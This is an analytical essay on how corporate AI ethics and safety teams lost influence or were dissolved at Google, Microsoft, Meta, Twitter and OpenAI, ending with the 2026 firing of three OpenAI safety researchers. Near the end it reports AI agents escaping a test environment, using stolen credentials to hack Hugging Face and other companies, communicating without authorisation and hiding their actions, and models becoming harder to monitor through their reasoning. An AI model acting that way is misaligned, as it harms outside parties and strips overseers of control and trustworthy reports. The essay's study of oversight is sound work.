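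The team's remaining members had already written to chief executive Sundar Pichai that December. They asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior job, take Kacholia out of their reporting line and commit publicly to academic integrity, and they wanted apologies from Kacholia and Dean, according to Eidelson and Bergen (2020) in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. On February 18 Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive who reported to Dean, in charge of all its responsible-AI work, then spread across ten teams. Grant and Bass (2021) described the move as an attempt to stabilize the groups after months of chaos. It also ended Kacholia's oversight of the ethics researchers, which was one of the team's demands.

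A day later, Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's departure without releasing the findings. Dean apologized for a lack of sensitivity, but not for the decision. Google promised to streamline the publication of research, add staff who work on retaining employees and handle sensitive departures differently. It would also tie vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). The pay change addressed a complaint in Gebru's email almost directly. She wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her for asking for things and then decided it should probably do some of them, according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*.

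Gebru had asked to know who was judging her work. Google's changes to research review were meant to make the process easier, but they would also give more people a say in it. Managers said that a new questionnaire would be in place by the middle of the year to help scientists through the process, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the existing review of "sensitive topics", which covered dozens of subjects including bias in Google's services, was confusing. But a Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

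*Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that Bengio, whom both women considered an ally, announced his resignation in April 2021. He went to Apple. David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, also quit in protest at Gebru's treatment.

### What caused the break

The paper's subject probably explains why managers intervened at all. Schwab (2021) pointed out in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that Google was using language models on almost every English search query. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Other papers also worried Google. Reuters had found that internal reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to keep them from casting the company's technology in a negative light.

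Google's treatment of one of those papers shows what a more accommodating author could expect. Nicholas Carlini and his co-authors had shown that language models can leak their training data. In a February 2021 email to hundreds of colleagues, Carlini wrote that Google's lawyers had changed "dangers" to "risks" and "concerns" to "considerations", and had deleted references to Google technology and the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted content. Google denied trying to control the tone and said that it had corrected legal terms. The paper came out without some of the information its readers most needed.

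Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious", and Google responded with a denial, BusinessLIVE reported. It had responded to Gebru by ending her employment. So neither criticizing language models nor sending colleagues an angry message was enough by itself to get a researcher dismissed immediately. The comparison is imperfect, because Carlini wrote while Google was trying to win back its researchers' trust and had strong reason to avoid another scandal. His email, as reported, also contained no threat to leave.

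Gebru's reputation among managers also mattered. Other researchers at Google told Simonite that authors can usually work through management's objections to a paper, but Gebru got little chance to do so. Google said that managers were guarded with their feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Some people suspected that responsible-AI groups with closer ties to product teams resented her team's intrusion on their territory. The public evidence doesn't settle how much each of these explanations matters, and Google's unpublished findings might have helped.

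Gebru sent the ultimatum and the email to colleagues on the same day, and Kacholia's reply dealt with both, so nobody outside Google can fully separate their effects. The ultimatum let Google call her departure a resignation, and the email gave it a reason not to wait. In Hirschman's terms, Gebru's threat of exit did not strengthen her voice, so Google's managers either did not fear losing her or badly misjudged what would follow.

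The case therefore offers only limited support for the view that high safety standards cost a team its influence. The team had persuaded Google to give up revenue from face recognition. Gebru's attempt to set terms for staying failed, but several managers already saw her as a source of trouble, and the dispute touched the company's main business. WIRED's *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) drew a broader conclusion, that research paid for by a company can never escape the company's interests. The face-recognition decision counts against the strongest version of that claim, although Google had much more to lose in search.

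### What followed outside Google

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing Gebru's dismissal. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and one academic turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. VentureBeat reported that some researchers pledged not to review papers from Google Research until it changed. Dean acknowledged in May 2021 that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

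The attempt to suppress the paper also made it famous. An academic who saw it after submission had thought it "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring. It was published with a note that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names, and it listed Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's list of press coverage, on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, includes dozens of articles in several languages. One headline from April 2022 was about a Google paper citing *Stochastic Parrots*.

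The paper's fame did not slow the technology down. Within months of its publication, Google announced that large language models would play a more central part in its search engine and voice assistant. The team's quiet conversation about Smart Reply had changed a product that Google's customers used every day, but no comparable change can be traced to the paper. The paper's effect on researchers, journalists and legislators may still have been larger, but is far harder to measure.

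Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organization modelled partly on her Google team. She wanted researchers to have an alternative to working for the military or a technology company. But few institutions outside the industry could match its data, computing power or salaries. DAIR staff could publish criticism of Google without its permission, but they could no longer get a feature changed by talking directly to an engineer.

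### The team after 2021

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff, but a year later the company gave few details. Alex Hanna, who had sent the team's letter to Pichai, left for DAIR in February 2022 with Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the team. Hanna later told Tech Brew (2022) that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened" and had seemed more like marketing. Croak said that Google was still expanding its responsible-AI teams and investing more in them. Hanna and Croak could both be right, since a company can expand its responsible-AI staff overall while its most independent group shrinks.

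More staff alone would not have restored the team's influence. Shortly before Google released its Bard chatbot in March 2023, it asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its scuba-diving advice could get people killed, but Google launched it anyway. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and the accounts of 18 current and former workers, described a company that had given its ethical commitments less priority as it raced to keep up with competitors. That competition might have overwhelmed Gebru and Mitchell too, had they still been at Google.

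## Teams dissolved at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter, 2020 to 2023

Gebru gave Google an ultimatum, so her case can't show what happens to a team that never issues one. Between late 2020 and the end of 2023, Microsoft, Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) and Twitter (now X) broke up at least six teams that studied or tried to reduce harm from the companies' products. As far as the public record shows, none of these teams threatened to quit or refused to approve a launch, so they should have been fairly safe if accommodation protects a team.

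### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes principles and rules for the whole company, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers apply them. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member said that colleagues would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, so the team showed them how and created rules where there were none. The team also devised a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change it. The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. According to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, it belonged to the group that researched and built Microsoft's AI services.

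Team members said they generally tried to support product development, and their warning about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written requests, fits that description. In 2022 the team reported that a request containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as "painting", produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In its memo, the team warned that this could harm Microsoft's brand as well as artists' incomes. It suggested blocking requests that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for the name.

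The team did something close to what Nanda later recommended. It described a problem that managers would recognize and offered two specific fixes, one of which might have made money. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither fix and released the tool in several test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made other, smaller changes.

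The tool came out in October 2022, the same month Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganization. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision to the staff in a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said the pressure from the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products could do to society. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures hadn't changed. He assured the staff that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of its work would happen within product teams. Most members transferred to other jobs at Microsoft. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating their team.

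The recording is better evidence than a press statement because Montgomery was speaking privately, five months before Microsoft dissolved the team. In the reported remarks, he didn't complain that the team had been difficult. He may have been sparing people's feelings, but pressure for speed is a plausible reason by itself. Microsoft told investors that every 1% of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

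Cost cutting is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's decision to close the team. The closure came during layoffs that affected 10,000 employees, but Microsoft had moved most of the team's members elsewhere before those layoffs began. The salaries of the seven remaining members were also tiny compared with the $11 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Any large cost would have come from delaying launches to follow the team's advice.

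### Why the Office of Responsible AI survived

Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. The office differed from Ethics and Society in its formal authority and position in the company.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, published in June 2022, requires product teams to notify the Office of Responsible AI if a planned AI system could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office reviews these "sensitive uses" and can attach requirements to them. Microsoft later said that the office had received more than 900 cases since 2019, including 300 in 2023, but the count doesn't show how many reviews changed a product. Designers could turn down help from the Ethics and Society team, but a product team that hid a sensitive use from the office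 was breaking a company rule.

A required review also makes a team harder to abolish. To close the office, Microsoft would have had to drop the requirement or find someone else to do the reviews. It could close Ethics and Society without doing either, because no required step depended on that team. Still, the company's leaders wrote the rules and could have changed them, so the office had authority only as long as they wanted it to.

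The two teams also answered to different executives. Ethics and Society was part of Montgomery's organization, so the executive who decided its size was under orders to ship OpenAI's models quickly. The office worked alongside Microsoft's lawyers and policy staff, under the company's president, Brad Smith. Executives there have to explain to governments and customers how Microsoft controls its AI, and an office that writes rules and keeps records helps them do it. Which executives a team answers to therefore seems to matter more than how close it is to them. Montgomery was close enough to the ethics team to hear its objections in person, but his own goals gave him little reason to protect it.

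A difference in strictness is the weakest of the possible explanations for why Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and dissolved Ethics and Society. The office wasn't obviously the more accommodating of the two. When Microsoft published the revised standard, it announced that it would retire tools that supposedly inferred people's emotions from their faces and restrict face recognition to customers it had approved, even though customers already used these features. Members of Ethics and Society said their team was trying to help products ship.

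Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and its Ethics and Society team did different work, and a comparison of only two teams can't separate the effect of the compulsory review from that of the reporting line. The office's survival also doesn't prove that it had much influence over the launches of 2022 and 2023. Former members of Ethics and Society thought the company had lost the people who turned the office's principles into decisions about products.

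### Facebook's narrow mandate for responsible AI

Facebook had carried out a similar reorganization in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. Alex Heath of The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was breaking up Civic Integrity, a unit of roughly 300 people that worked on the platform's role in elections. The unit had been central to disputes over how to treat Donald Trump's posts and over Facebook's influence in politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. Its members joined a larger organization under vice president Guy Rosen. A Facebook spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company was proud of its work on hate speech and the election and would keep investing in it.

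Before the 2020 vote, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met regularly with an election team drawn from across the company. By the 2022 elections, about 60 people worked mainly on elections and others spent part of their time on them, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. This suggests that teams that gain access to executives during a crisis can lose it afterward. Frances Haugen, a product manager in Civic Integrity, later said its break-up convinced her that Facebook would not invest enough to keep the platform from being dangerous. She left in 2021 and gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and the press.

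Facebook's Responsible AI team lost influence in a different way, as the range of problems it worked on narrowed even though its budget grew. Hao (2021) traced the team's history in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* by interviewing its leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and current and former employees. Quiñonero had built much of the technology that matched advertisements and posts to Facebook's users. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have taken data from millions of accounts, Facebook asked him to examine how its algorithms affected society.

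He started with five people. They hoped to write guidelines for product teams and eventually to become a central hub that could stop AI projects that violated those guidelines. One early proposal would have hidden comments with extreme views unless a reader chose to see them. But the team received few resources, and many of its ideas were never adopted.

That August, Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and made bias in AI its main job. The team then received more money and staff. It developed Fairness Flow, a tool that measures whether a model is equally accurate for different groups, such as speakers with different accents. The work was useful because Facebook was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for bias, and the US housing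 department soon accused the company of using race to decide who saw advertisements for homes.

The team had no mandate to change the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Hao asked Facebook for a list of all its related projects and found that no other team had that mandate either. Quiñonero told her that his team couldn't study everything. A Facebook spokesperson said that several teams with the relevant expertise shared the work, and denied that the company had chosen to focus on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation. She said the company had created the team "because it was the right thing to do".

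Hao's account shows how a team can accommodate a company without agreeing to a compromise, if its staff stop suggesting projects that leaders would otherwise have to forbid. Employees' pay depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop those that met resistance from above. A former researcher said his team had found that users who seemed depressed could drift towards increasingly negative posts, and had proposed showing them fewer of these posts. Leaders hesitated because they did not want anything to reduce the time and attention people gave the site. Facebook said it could find no record of the proposal.

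Even on bias, the team could only advise. Product teams didn't have to use Fairness Flow, and Facebook didn't enforce the guidelines on what counted as fair. Under those guidelines, an accurate detector should flag more posts from whichever political side posted more misinformation. Suppose one side shares 100 false posts and the other shares 50. A detector that catches 80% of each would flag 80 posts from the first side and 40 from the second. To make the numbers equal, Facebook would have to ignore 40 of the false posts it caught from the first side or flag 40 accurate posts from the second.

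Hao reported that members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president, nevertheless insisted that misinformation models affect conservatives and liberals equally. If a model affected conservatives more, they stopped its release and demanded changes. A former researcher said they blocked a detector of medical misinformation that had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and that the change they required would have made it useless. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behaviour and declined to comment on the record about the models.

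If the researcher is right, the policy team took a stricter position than any of the safety teams, and it could halt a release. It still kept its influence, and Kaplan, its head, became Meta's chief global affairs officer in 2025. The team's demands protected the company from powerful Republicans who might regulate it, and Zuckerberg already wanted that protection. So colleagues and executives object to inflexibility only when it makes them give up something they value and they see little in return.

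### From central teams to product teams at Meta

Meta had another small group, Responsible Innovation, founded in 2018 by Margaret Stewart, a vice president. It consulted users, academics and privacy specialists about the possible harm from new features. For example, it advised Facebook Dating not to let people filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer. In 2021 Stewart published a blog post explaining why she was optimistic about the group's work, and a year later Meta disbanded the group.

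Meta was under financial pressure. Taylor (2022) noted in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that the company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and that its share price had dropped by more than half that year. But the savings from dissolving the team must have been small, because it had only about two dozen members and Meta said it would give most of them other work, although it guaranteed nobody a job.

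Meta denied that it was giving up on studying the potential negative impacts of Facebook and Instagram. In a statement quoted by APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*, a spokesman called the work "more of a priority than ever". He said Meta was placing specialists directly in its most important product areas and had more people doing such work within product teams than two years earlier.

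Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, sending most of its members to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. The company said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI. The team had published more than 20 "system cards", public explanations of how AI chooses what people see on Facebook and Instagram, though some insiders wondered why the cards had taken so long. Benzinga, citing Business Insider, reported that the team had begun concentrating on regulatory compliance in 2022. Jérôme Pesenti, Meta's former head of AI, thought this change reasonable but said that not everyone had welcomed it.

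Michael Bennett, who leads responsible AI work at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget two explanations that could both be true. The team may have contributed too little to revenue, or Meta may have wanted to spread its expertise around the company. Montgomery had given the second explanation at Microsoft, and it deserves to be taken seriously because specialists who work beside engineers learn about a feature early, when it is easier to change. Google's ethics team got Smart Reply changed by talking to an engineer on the project, and an embedded specialist can have such conversations every day.

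But specialists embedded in product teams usually report to the person whose launch they might delay, so nobody may be able to take an objection to someone more senior. They also see only their own product, so nobody may notice a problem that several products share. Meta could therefore have more people working on responsible innovation, as it said it did, and still hear fewer objections that its product leaders would rather avoid. Headcounts alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened. The number of launches that such staff changed or delayed, before and after the reorganizations, would be much more informative, but Meta has not published it.

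In May 2025 the American public broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta also planned to automate up to 90% of its formal risk reviews. Previously, human assessors had to approve new features and updates before they reached users. Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists what the team must do before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new or complicated issues. That October it cut jobs in its risk organization, telling staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual review.

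An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission obliges Meta to review its products for privacy risks, so it could not abolish the review as it had the Responsible Innovation team. It could still decide how much human judgement the review involved, so formal authority protects the review better than the people who carry it out. Automation may catch routine problems more consistently than tired staff do, but a questionnaire depends on the product team describing its own project honestly and on somebody having thought of the right questions.

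### Twitter's published audits

Rumman Chowdhury, one of the experts Hao had consulted about Facebook, was surprised that its Responsible AI team discussed fairness and inclusion but not the problems the company was best known for. Twitter soon bought her start-up and put her in charge of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. In April 2021 Twitter described the team's job as assessing unintended harm from its algorithms and helping to decide which problems to tackle first. The role was advisory, but Twitter let the team publish its findings.

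Its first well-known audit concerned the software that cropped photographs. In 2020 users had complained that the software favoured white faces over Black ones. It scored every part of a picture by how likely people were predicted to look at it, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, showed that this last step can magnify a small bias, because a face that scores only slightly higher than another still gets the whole crop.

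The researchers tested Twitter's image-cropping software on pairs of faces. Without bias, it would have picked each face half the time. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), Twitter reported an 8% difference from that rate in favour of women over men and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The researchers found no evidence that the software tended to focus on women's bodies, which was another complaint. Yee and colleagues recommended removing the automatic crop rather than adjusting its scores, because even a balanced one would take the choice away from the person posting the picture. Twitter agreed that people should make that decision and began showing standard-sized photographs in full.

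The team's advice probably helped change a product used by millions of people, though other factors also favored the change. Users had already complained publicly, and Twitter was testing full-sized photographs two months before it released the results. Showing the whole picture also cost the company little.

The second audit examined how Twitter ranked posts on users' home pages, which mattered far more to the business. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept showing a random 1% of users the newest posts first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used this group as a comparison to calculate how much more likely users with personalized ranking were to see posts from each party's legislators. A figure of 100% means that ranking doubled the party's reach.

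Huszár and colleagues found that the main right-wing party gained more from the ranking system than the main left-wing one in six of the seven countries they studied. The gap was largest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Contrary to a common belief, far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. The researchers could not say why the right gained more. Conservative politicians might, for example, write posts that attract more replies, which the ranking system then rewards.

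Few companies would have published such a result. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* praised Twitter for it in November 2021, but warned that "teams like this are fragile" because leaders can lose interest or cut budgets. Chowdhury's colleague Jutta Williams said much more research was needed, and Twitter announced no change to its ranking comparable to the end of automatic cropping. According to Wired's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team*, Georgia Tech professor Mark Riedl later said the team's effect within Twitter was hard to judge from outside. Twitter allowed the team to be candid, which is valuable to outsiders but doesn't by itself change what a company does.

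Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company began laying off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. All but one member of the ethics team lost their jobs, according to former members' posts collected by Gizmodo (2022). Twitter also closed its human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists and dissidents.

A few days before the layoffs, Chowdhury told WIRED that the company had instructed her team "not to rock the boat". The quotation, which Tangermann repeats in *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm*, doesn't establish who gave the instruction or how the team responded. The team was cut even though its work was in line with Musk's public call for Twitter's algorithm to be open to inspection. It had spent more than a year studying the algorithm and publishing the results.

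### Cost cutting, new owners and the limits of goodwill

Fortune (2023) reported that ethics teams were among the first that technology companies cut in their push for efficiency in 2022 and 2023, although Microsoft, Meta and Google all insisted that ethics remained central to their work. The cuts were uneven. If Twitter had laid off half its employees at random, even a team of ten would have had only about a 1% chance of losing nine or more. Companies choose which functions to keep, so this shows that somebody thought Twitter could do without the team's work, but not that Musk disliked its opinions.

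A shortage of money explains why the companies were cutting jobs, but not why they cut these teams. An advisory team is an easy choice because the company's products still run the next day, and any harm its advice would have prevented may not appear for months. Even considerably lower standards would not change either fact. To become harder to cut, a team needs other people to depend on it, for example by running a compulsory review, maintaining a tool that engineers use every day or doing work that an executive relies on.

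Twitter's case also shows how quickly goodwill can stop protecting a team. Managers remember that a team was reasonable about the last launch, but a new owner does not, and Musk removed many of the executives who did. At Microsoft the leaders stayed the same but their priorities changed. In both cases, no one later felt obliged to the team for its years of cooperation.

This changes the earlier example of a team facing four launches. If standards did not erode and a failed stand led to dissolution, the team needed a 68% chance of success to make holding out worthwhile. That assumed an accommodating team would survive all four rounds. If the company instead has a 50% chance of closing the team after each round for reasons unrelated to its stance, accommodation removes an average of 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + 0.875 units of risk, or about 13.1. A successful stand in the first round removes 20 units,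 and the later rounds remove another 6.1 on average, for a total of 26.1. The required chance of success falls to 13.1/26.1, or 50%.

An insecure team thus has less reason to save its goodwill, because it may be dissolved before it can use it. That doesn't mean Ethics and Society should have threatened to resign over the image generator. Montgomery was under so much pressure to ship that the threat's chance of success might have been far below 50%, and the members who moved to product teams may have done some good there. But a team that gives way on an important safeguard in return for future influence should ask who is promising that influence, and whether that person will still be in charge when the team needs it.

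## OpenAI's safety teams and the dismissals of 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to keep AI systems under control once they became much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. That was far more computing power than Shlegeris later imagined for his ten insiders. The team also had a powerful leader in Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, who ran it with the researcher Jan Leike, but it lasted only ten months.

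### The promise of 20%

People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never come close to receiving the promised share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI also hadn't said whether the team would get an equal part each year or most of it at the end, so leaders could refuse a request in the first year without clearly breaking the promise. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company doubled its capacity over the next year, the full amount would have come to a tenth of the new total.

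Sutskever then lost his position in a fight that had little directly to do with the team. On November 17, 2023, he and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Altman returned within a week.

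The evidence is mixed on whether the board fired Altman to make OpenAI safer, as people often say. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Altman returned, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, said the following year that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors had more formal power than any safety team, but their decision was reversed within days because 700 people, almost everyone the company needed, threatened to leave. Gebru had gained nothing when she threatened to leave Google on her own.

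Sutskever left the board, then left the company on May 14, 2024. Leike resigned within hours. Three days later, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He wrote that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more closely with the rest of its research. Leike went to Anthropic, which an earlier group of OpenAI staff had founded.

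The Superalignment team asked for something OpenAI had already promised, and no public account describes the team as uncompromising. The company refused the team's requests for months before its leaders said anything in public. In that respect, the case is evidence against accommodation, although a public complaint in early 2024 might have ended the team sooner.

Leike's exit may have achieved something his internal objections had not. Later that May, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was at first a member, but he left in September 2024, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The resignations were probably one of several reasons for these changes. The power to delay releases went to directors, though, not to the staff who test the models.

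That May, Vox also reported that departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI's governance team in April, had refused to sign. Altman apologized, and OpenAI dropped the terms. The silence of people who left before then is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

### Three more reorganizations

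OpenAI has since broken up or rearranged three other groups that worked on safety or on its mission.

| Team | Date | What changed | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Dissolved after both leaders resigned | It was integrating the work across its research |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Dissolved when its leader left; members joined other teams | It supported the leader's decision to do policy research outside the industry |
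| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Broken up; its six or seven members moved to other teams | Routine reorganization in a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | July 2026 | Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, divided by subject | It had not disbanded the team |

Some of these changes put much more safety work at risk than others. AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. Its leader, Miles Brundage, chose to leave because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Mission Alignment, which mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became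 OpenAI's "chief futurist", a post he had left by August.

The Preparedness team had the more consequential job of assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designing ways to contain them, so it supplied much of what the Safety Advisory Group needed to make its recommendations. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added a denial from OpenAI. A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

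The two sides disagree more about what to call the change than about the facts. Neither disputes that OpenAI had given responsibility for each kind of risk to senior people in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to a narrower assignment on self-improving AI. The work continued, but the group no longer had a leader who worked only on catastrophic risk.

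That post had never been stable. Aleksander Madry held it from late 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had earlier led Facebook's Responsible AI team, held it next and then moved to recruiting. Scandinaro lasted about five months. Building trust with colleagues over several launches, as Nanda recommends, takes longer than that.

OpenAI described the change as streamlining. It came as the company prepared to go public. The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI had also shut down its video app, Sora, so safety staff were not the only ones affected. But in the same month, the company moved its safety organization back into research, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left.

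### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024, a month before Leike resigned, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. In June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI. He had also given board members a memo criticizing the company's protection against theft by foreign governments, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. The company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

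The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January on the grounds of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, telling colleagues that she feared it would harm some users and that the company's safeguards could not reliably keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised there.

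Her objection concerned a specific product, so it was closer to a safety team's ordinary work than Aschenbrenner's memo was. But her dismissal after objecting is weak evidence that the objection caused it, particularly since OpenAI gave an unrelated reason and has published none of its evidence for that reason. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's finding was right, or whether it would have treated a supporter of the product the same way.

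### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done.

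OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to investigate. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organization, examine internal records. Their report, published in late August, showed outsiders how large the attack had been. The researchers called their investigation "brief", and others in the field began asking for evaluators to get more regular access.

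An investigation of this kind needs employees who will explain the company's records to outsiders. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By early October, OpenAI had fired both of them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI did not name the three, but said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to a Bloomberg source cited in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), the three had allegedly given company information, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models.

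Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all worked close to decisions that mattered to the company. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published on October 8, describes their jobs. Korbak had helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and had investigated why its newest "Astra-class" models were harder to monitor through their chain of thought. Wang was a program manager who helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

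Each of them gave a different account of the reason OpenAI had offered. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and he got nothing in writing. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

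Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. According to the letter, he discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sending them out.

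Wang, whose case did not involve outside groups, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

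The three also answered rumours. On September 1 The Information had published an article about a technique that might make the Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that they were not the source and did not know who was, and that the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard about a leaked board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

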